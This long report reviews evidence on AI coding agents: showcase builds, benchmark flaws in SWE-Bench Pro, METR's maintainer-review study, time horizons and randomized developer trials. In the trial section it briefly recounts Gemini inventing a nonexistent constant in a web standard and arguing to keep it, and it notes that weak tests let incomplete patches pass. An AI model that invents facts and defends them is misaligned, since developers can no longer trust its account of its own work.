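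Lin ran the old system and a redesigned one on the same task, with the same models and time limit, using four combinations of planner and worker models. After four hours, the new system's programs passed 73% to 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's. All four of the new system's programs later reached 100%. The cost ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, to $10,565, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles. The workers accounted for most of the difference, costing $411 in the first case and $9,373 in the second.

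With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. But its agents also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and at one point it had three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language, because planners had independently started the same work. Lin had to pause it before the end of the second hour. Companies often track commits, but here that measure would have favored the wrong system.

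The amount of code was just as misleading. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the new system needed only 4,645 lines.

SQLite has roughly 150,000 lines of C. A program a thirtieth of that size can't do everything SQLite does, however neat its code, so the hidden tests must cover only part of the job. SQLite also has to survive a power cut while saving, repair damaged files and open databases created twenty years ago, and a set of queries with known answers tests little of that.

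Outsiders have had less to examine here than with the browser. Cursor published the code of one run, in which Opus 4.8 did everything alone, a setup that was not among the four combinations Cursor had graded strictly. Lin wrote that the code looked great at first glance but that nobody at Cursor had analysed it in depth.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

The largest of these projects by line count was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

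The proof is also a software project, since it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a theorem is a kind of specification and a proof is a program that meets it. A computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic, and Lean rejects the whole proof if any step fails. People don't have to read the 17 million lines, but they still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure it matches Riemann's conjecture, and confirm that the proof assumes nothing extra.

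The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about two-fifths as long as the Linux kernel's source, too long for any team of reviewers to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, still certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. The kernel's maintainers have no program like Lean's proof checker for verifying that a new driver is correct.

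A second version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the release. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that his computer checks had confirmed both versions.

Both versions prove the same thing, but the first was about 220 times as long as the second. Measuring progress in lines would therefore show a drop of more than 99% during an exceptionally productive week for mathematics. The short version is more useful to mathematicians because a person might one day read it and understand why the hypothesis is true.

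This is also the clearest case of agents producing something that people wanted but could not make themselves. It shows that agents can complete a large project when a computer can check every step. It is much weaker evidence about the booking company, where no program can check whether a clinic will be happy with the cancellation button.

### Changing programs that people already use

The browser, the compiler and the database had no users. Examples of agents doing large jobs on existing products are harder to find, but Lin's January post briefly described two alongside the browser, both on Cursor's own code.

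In the larger project, agents migrated the user interface of Cursor's editor from a toolkit called Solid to React, a more common one. In just over three weeks, they added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The new code passed Cursor's automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review, and he did not report that the company had merged it.

In the other, narrower job, an agent rewrote the code that renders video in an upcoming product, making it 25 times as fast and adding smooth zooming. Cursor merged this work and expected to release it to customers soon. Lin reported no merge for the other two projects in the post. Anthropic's Cowork, which Claude wrote almost entirely, did reach customers, but it was a new product with no existing users whose habits it could disrupt.

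### What the builds share and what they leave out

The table sets each build beside whatever could show that the result was right.

| Build | Lines of code | What the result had to match | Users beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | 1 to 3 million | Web standards, sample images | None |
| embedding-shapes' browser | 20,000 | Web standards | None |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | Test suites, GCC's results | None |
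| Cursor's SQLite copy | 4,645 to 64,305 | Documentation, hidden tests | None |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | 17 million, then 76,000 | Lean's rules | None |
| Cursor's move to React | 266,000 added, 193,000 removed | The existing editor and its tests | Cursor's customers |

In each of the first five projects, somebody had defined success before the agents began. Willison had predicted a browser built mostly by AI, though not until 2029, and called conformance suites "the cheat code" for such a project. A conformance suite is an existing set of automatic tests for whether a program meets a published standard, and such suites exist for both the web and C. Agents do well with goals like these because they can try, fail and try again without asking anyone. With the standard settled, nobody has to argue about what to build, as the booking company's staff do, and that argument can take longer than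 writing the code.

Most of the goals were also things people had built before. The source code of several C compilers and browsers is public, and AI models have almost certainly been trained on it. A copy of an existing program is therefore weaker evidence that agents can build new products than its size suggests. Copying can't explain the Riemann proof, since there was no earlier proof.

Nobody was waiting for the results of these projects. Jason Gorman, who runs the British software consultancy Codemanship, saw the FastRender browser as proof that agents can produce, on a large scale, software that doesn't work. His criticism is partly out of date, since the browser did run. Red Hot Cyber's article ends with a question that remains more relevant, which is when customers would get to say what they think of the software if agents can write three million lines in a week.

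Case reports also leave out the attempts that nobody published. Lin mentioned the old system's trouble with SQLite only when he could report a success. He had also wanted to include OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the July comparison, but its agents fell into runaway loops unlike anything he had seen from other models, and he dropped it because he had no time to adjust the instructions. Lin and Carlini were unusually candid about these problems, but a company whose agents spent $20,000 on a compiler that never worked would have little reason to write about it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the famous projects.

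Showcases also don't show what an ordinary developer should expect. Cursor gave Lin access to a great deal of computing power, and Carlini is an expert who had run the same task on several models. A better study would start with a set of projects and report on all of them, whatever the outcome. Tahir, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale when they used Cursor, with human guidance, to generate ten large projects and then assessed the design of the code. The sample is small and the researchers chose the projects, but the results include any failures.

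The browser's agents ran for a week and the compiler's for two, too short a time to show how much work either program would take to maintain. Carlini's account hints that maintaining the compiler would be difficult. Towards the end, he tried hard to remove its remaining limitations but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked before.

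## Tests on fixed tasks and whether passing code is usable

A benchmark can provide the success rate missing from showcase projects. Researchers choose a set of tasks in advance, give every AI system the same ones, and count the failures as well as the successes. They usually grade the results automatically, so benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade.

### How a coding benchmark works

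SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, uses real issues from open-source projects that developers had already fixed in pull requests containing new tests. An agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a set of code edits. The patch passes if automated testing shows that the new tests, which the agent has never seen, succeed and that the project's older tests that passed before still pass. Human reviewers later screened the tasks for fairness and kept 500, from 12 projects, as SWE-bench Verified.

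At the booking company, such an issue might say that a patient with two appointments on one day can cancel only the earlier one. The hidden test would create such a patient, cancel the later appointment and check that the earlier one is still there. It would not check whether another developer could understand the code.

The November 2026 study *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* sorts coding benchmarks into four kinds: repairs to existing projects, command-line tasks, very long tasks of mixed types, and whole programs or libraries that an agent builds from scratch.

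### Faults in the tests themselves

Developers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to consider other solutions, which causes problems when the tests are used to grade other solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* measured the extent of these problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after concluding that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of models' ability, partly because of contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers during training. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

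An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks that looked faulty. AI agents with access to the repository investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, five engineers to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

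Some of the broken tasks had tests that accept only one solution, such as a function with a particular name that the instructions never mention. In others, the instructions left out a requirement that the tests check, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults can cause good code to fail. A fourth favours the agents, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. At the booking company, a test with only one appointment per patient would pass a cancellation button that fails for patients with two. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

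With 30% of tasks broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests can explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unwritten requirement or remembered it from training. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

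### What maintainers did with passing patches

Even a sound test leaves out things that a project's owners care about. To measure the difference, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified for a study published in March 2026. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub much as they would any others, and either accepted each one or requested changes.

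The 296 patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. This seemed to be rare, since the maintainers approved a failed patch for only one of the 27 issues involved.

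The maintainers reviewing the patches did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that had originally fixed these issues, all merged by the projects years earlier. They accepted only 68%, possibly because standards had changed since or because reviewers differ. They also rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being ready, so many of their objections must have concerned finishing touches.

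METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum score, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this scale, the maintainers' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after this allowance for reviewers' inconsistency, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

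The maintainers gave their reasons for each rejection:

- **Code quality.** The code was wordy, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch solved the issue but broke other code.
- **Core function.** The patch did not solve the problem, although it had passed the tests. This is the kind of failure that weak tests let through.

The mix of these reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted, but many of its failures now concerned only quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The faults were becoming less serious, so it is risky to apply the one-half figure to agents of late 2026.

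METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and a chance to revise, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. A patch that needs ten minutes of tidying also counts as a rejection, although it may have saved a developer an afternoon. Other choices in the study favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which reviewers often ask for, and the tasks were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

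The gap also seemed to be widening, because merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counts only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to about 4 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The difference does not appear for scikit-learn. The gap itself appears in all three projects and is the more reliable finding.

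### From pass rates to a time horizon

A pass rate depends on which tasks the designers chose, so 60% on one benchmark means something different from 60% on another. METR puts agents on a common scale, called the time horizon, by recording how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks and then having AI agents attempt the same ones. One task, described by Understanding AI, takes a programmer about eight hours and requires writing custom code for graphics chips so that a tool for trade executions keeps all its functions. On this scale, GPT-2, a model from 2019, could handle tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could handle tasks that take them about three hours.

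A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR doesn't have enough tasks of every length to read this off directly, so it fits a curve. The standard version assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has one-to-one odds of success, or 50%. Suppose H is 40 hours and β is 1. A 20-hour task then has odds of two to one, or 67%, and an 80-hour task has a 33% chance. For an 80% chance the odds must be four to one, so the task can take at most 10 hours. If β were 0.6, that limit would drop to about 4 hours. Two models with the same 40-hour horizon can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they complete a day's work.

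A 50% horizon of one week means that an agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human a week. The agent may finish much sooner, and the figure doesn't mean that it can do half of an employee's weekly work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, explains that the human times are probably too long for people who know their own code, because METR's testers approach each task as a new hire or contractor would, without a project member's background. A task that takes such a person a week might take the maintainer two days.

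The tasks are also self-contained and come with a way to score the result, whereas a week of work on a real project usually includes questions to colleagues and changes of plan. At a 50% success rate, someone still has to find out which tasks failed, and that can take a long time when each would have taken a person a week.

#### How firm the numbers are

Time horizon estimates are much less certain for the newest models than for older ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks, and a test that is too easy can't distinguish a strong model from a very strong one. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often estimated how long those would take humans without timing anyone.

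Time-horizon estimates also depend on the method used. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in its own curve-fitting, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

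*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. Including the people who failed makes the tasks look longer and raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

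The doubling time is more reliable, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. It moved by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. It could change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a larger change than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

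### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information for the figures, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

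This is faster than people close to the work had expected. In January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The models reached about 40 hours, or one working week, six weeks before the end of the year. The new figure has the same weakness as the old one, though, because most human times for the added tasks are estimates.

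The update also covered work whose quality can't be checked quickly and automatically. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article repeats both findings, but its summary says that no model cleared the bar.

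METR's quoted rating contradicts that summary. The other two statements can both be true if the rating measures a design's quality and usefulness means that METR would run it, since a sound design may still not be worth a researcher's time. On this reading, the models improved a good deal in a year but had not yet produced anything METR wanted.

In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation for such gaps, given by Newsroom America, is that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can give the score at once. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, partly because there are few such tasks.

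Software development includes both kinds of work. A test can show within seconds whether the cancellation button works. Judging whether the code will still be easy to change in three years is closer to METR's judgment tasks, and so are many of the code quality issues METR's maintainers complained about.

#### Real requests inside companies

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used those figures and similar ones from Google to attack the chart. According to Faisal, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that METR's method would have given the same models task lengths 41 times as long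 as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

The ratios probably exaggerate the difference. METR had not measured those horizons. Naam extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its assessment of Anthropic. Also, if one request in five fails for a reason unrelated to its length, such as unclear wording or a missing password, an agent can't reliably reach the 80% threshold even on the shortest tasks, so its measured horizon will be very short however capable it is. Employees also know their own systems, so a job that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers much longer. Naam answers some of these objections in an addendum, including the one about impossible tasks.

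A gap would remain after all these corrections, since OpenAI itself reports one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also gives evidence of a gap. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its index, met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch does research, so this is only indirect evidence about software companies.

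### Whole programs and whole releases

A long, self-contained task may not resemble work on a large project, where an agent has to fit its changes into existing code or design something others can build on. Several newer benchmarks use a whole program or a whole release as the task.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an empty folder, a document describing what a program should do, and a list of the commands and function names it must offer. The agent has two hours to build the program. The 17 tasks come from open-source projects, including security libraries and command-line tools, and the agent can't access the original code. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

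The designers also protected the benchmark against the faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Before releasing a task, they required an adapted copy of the original project to pass all the tests, which catches tests that reject good work. Copies with deliberate errors had to fail, which catches tests that check too little.

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in a program called OpenCode. In the other software that the researchers tried, the models solved 12 and 11, respectively. The program that runs a model may therefore matter almost as much as the choice between two leading models, although each figure comes from a single run and luck could account for some of the difference.

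Most of the failed runs came close to passing. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and software on all 17 tasks, and 172 of the 306 runs failed. In 51 of those, the tests never produced a complete result, for example because the agent ran out of time or never submitted its work. Of the other 121, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. All-or-nothing scoring is harsh on nearly complete work, but that work would still fail a user who needs the missing function. A developer would also have to find what was missing without the hidden tests, in code that nobody on the team had written.

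The best score may overstate what agents can do with an unfamiliar program. The researchers deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that the models had very probably seen in training. They changed the names, but a model can still recognize a project and recall its code.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the requirements document as well. The agent gets a finished program that it can run, along with its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. In May 2026, none of nine models reproduced any program completely, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. The agents tended to put a whole program into one file, which human developers rarely do because it is hard for several people to work on one huge file.

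Results like these become outdated quickly. Two months later, Cursor's teams of agents passed every hidden test for their copy of SQLite, though Cursor wrote the tests itself and used a far larger system. In November, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* still described three hard build-from-scratch tasks on which a single agent passed only about half the hidden tests.

An agent that starts from nothing also avoids the difficulty of working with existing code. *RoadmapBench* (2026) tests agents on 115 real upgrades of open-source software, drawn from 17 repositories in five programming languages. In each task, the agent has to make many changes at once to take a project from one version to the next. In May 2026, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 39.1% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 5.2%.

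The cleanest comparison between small and large changes comes from SWE-EVO, an older benchmark described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). Its tasks are also the size of a release and touch 21 files on average. GPT-5, working in the agent software OpenHands, completed 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The model and software were the same, so a weaker agent can't explain the drop. However, larger changes must pass hundreds of tests, so even a small mistake is more likely to make the whole task fail.

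| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | An existing project and a release-sized change | 21% (GPT-5, the only result quoted here) | 2025 |
| ProgramBench | A working program and its documentation | No program fully reproduced | May 2026 |
| RoadmapBench | An existing project and the changes for its next version | 39.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | May 2026 |
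| Zero2Repo | An empty folder and a description | 15 of 17 (GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |

The tasks differ as much as the models do, so the rows do not show a trend. Zero2Repo tested newer models than RoadmapBench, so the two scores do not show whether agents find it harder to work with existing code than to start from an empty folder. The models released since May would very probably score above 39.1%.

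In all four benchmarks, the task was set in advance and the agent's work ended once its code was graded. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) removes the second simplification. It replays the history of open-source projects as a series of dependent milestones, and the agent works on the same codebase throughout. An agent that has put a whole program into one file then has to build the next feature on top of it.

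## Experiments that time developers with and without AI

Benchmarks don't measure the developer's time. Even when an agent's code passes a hidden test, someone may have spent an hour explaining the task and another hour checking the result. To find out whether people work faster with AI, researchers have to time them working with and without it. The main difficulty is making the two sets of work comparable.

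Suppose a manager at the booking company finds that recent changes made with the agent took an average of 10 hours and the others took 16. The developers may have given the agent simple jobs, such as rewording the reminder email, and kept the cancellation rules for themselves. The gap would then exist even if the agent were useless. Comparing developers who use the agent with those who don't has the same weakness, because early adopters may have been faster to begin with. A randomized experiment assigns the tool to tasks or people by chance, so hard tasks and fast developers are spread about evenly between the two groups. The remaining difference reflects the tool's effect plus some luck, and the confidence interval shows how much luck could matter.

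### Experiments with autocomplete

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran an early controlled trial of GitHub Copilot. They paid programmers to write an HTTP server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. But an HTTP server is a small program with many published examples, so the model had probably seen plenty of them in training.

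Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues then ran randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Developers with the AI tool completed 26% more tasks, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) adds that less experienced developers gained more. It separately cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need*.

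Some trials count output instead of timing the work, and the count can rise without more work being done. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a developer can split the same work into more of them. The Bank for International Settlements published a trial that found 55% more output, but it counted lines of code, which has the same problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the literature, found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, of which a typical study used five. Two studies with different results may therefore have measured different things.

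These results are also dated, because nearly all the studies examined autocomplete or chat rather than agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that all of them did, but in METR's first trial, developers used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks for which they could use AI.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The researchers wanted to study real work on large projects by people who knew the code, with the tasks set before anyone learned whether AI was allowed.

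"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" reports an experiment with 16 open-source developers, who averaged five years and 1,500 commits on their projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting bigger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task.

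When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models for code. When AI was not allowed, METR banned all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but permitted search engines. The developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked and usually recorded their screens. For each task, they submitted a pull request, made the corrections reviewers asked for, and reported the time they had spent before and after review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

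They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare the two sides fairly, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

A coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Before comparing times, the analysis adjusted for how long developers had forecast each task would take without AI, as a measure of its difficulty. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%, because the coin flips happened to assign somewhat harder tasks to the AI group.

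Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also offered money for accurate forecasts to 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted 38%. Afterward, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%.

### Why the work took longer

METR staff labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading AI output, and doing nothing visible. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%.

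Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two concern the developers' knowledge. AI slowed them most on familiar kinds of tasks, where they rarely needed to look anything up. One developer wrote that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" in a specialized part of the code that he maintained. Another, who was working for the first time with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer commits code, thought that AI had saved him three hours.

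The developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One described a line of code that looked unnecessary but kept an old format working. The AI had no way of knowing this, and it was hard to explain.

The size of the projects added to the problem, since the tools sometimes edited unrelated parts of a long file. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded all of that work and did it by hand.

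The fifth cause is that developers believed the AI was saving them time. Unlike the other four, it explains why they kept using the AI when they were free to ignore it. Becker and colleagues present all five causes as suggestive because the trial was too small to test each one separately.

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, published an account that fits these findings. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has over a million lines of code. He finished 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. When he asked Cursor's agent for a long series of tests, it did not follow the conventions in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Denicola writes that such differences of style would hardly matter in a new or throwaway project. Google's Gemini also added a constant that does not exist in the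 web standard it was supposed to implement, and generated arguments for keeping it.

### Objections to the trial

Some readers blamed the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. At first the data gave this explanation some support, because the tasks of the one developer with more than 50 hours of practice suggested a gain of roughly 25% with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks cut the gain among experienced users to about zero. Denicola also doubts that lack of practice was the problem, because he found the agent easy to learn. Two developers are too few to settle the question, but the data no longer support the inexperience explanation.

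The developers reported their own times, but the lengths of their screen recordings give a similar slowdown, 25% compared with 24% from the reports on the same tasks. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings of tasks without AI. Denicola wondered about bad luck, since one of his AI tasks took over four hours instead of the half hour he had forecast. But AI tasks took longer at nearly every point in the range, from the quickest to the slowest, so a few very slow ones can't account for the result.

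Extra features do not seem to explain the slowdown. The developers did write 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they used AI, although that difference could be chance. But those who said that AI had tempted them into doing more slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down most if added features were the cause.

The criticism that the trial had few participants is harder to answer. With 16 developers and an interval that begins at a 2% slowdown, the trial shows that large gains were very unlikely in this setting, but it can't distinguish a trivial slowdown from a serious one. One of METR's alternative calculations, which accounts for chance variation in the choice of developers as well as tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval.

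The biggest limitation of Becker and colleagues' experiment as evidence about current tools is its date. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when Claude Code was a research preview. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively, never leaving it to finish a job alone. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often build the core of tasks from several of these projects, but it usually left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. They wrote that they expected better tools to change the result.

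### Feeling faster

The gap between what developers felt and what METR measured may persist even if the 19% slowdown does not. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. They were wrong only about how AI would affect their speed, and finishing the work did not correct the mistake, because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never sees how long it would have taken by hand.

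Denicola offers another explanation. Getting the agent to write dozens of similar tests became a kind of game, which was more fun than typing them, though he doubts it was any faster. Other participants told METR that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work. A developer can reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 tiring ones, but an employer who believes the job now takes 80 minutes will budget too little time for it.

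Reported gains have since grown a great deal. In a 2026 METR survey, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast, though they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Subtracting the error found in the 2025 trial would not correct these answers, because the tools have changed and people who now hand over whole jobs may be saving too much time to misjudge it. The trial does show that experienced professionals can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even right after doing the work.

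### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original participants and 47 new ones submitted over 800 tasks from 143 repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original trial. METR kept the same method but changed the pay to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues), published on February 24, 2026, reports the results.

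| Group | Data from | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | August 2025 onward | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | August 2025 onward | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers are the better comparison over time, and their interval barely overlaps the one from the first trial. This is some evidence of real improvement within a year, although it comes from only ten people.

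Posts soon claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not reported this and had called its own data an unreliable signal of how much AI currently helps.

### Refusals and withheld tasks

The main problem with METR's trial was that more developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people who expected the most from AI, and if they were right, it understates the time saved. One participant compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

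Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours and that would take him 20. This also makes the measured saving too small, possibly by a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 6% of the time, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of half. If he withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of 6%.

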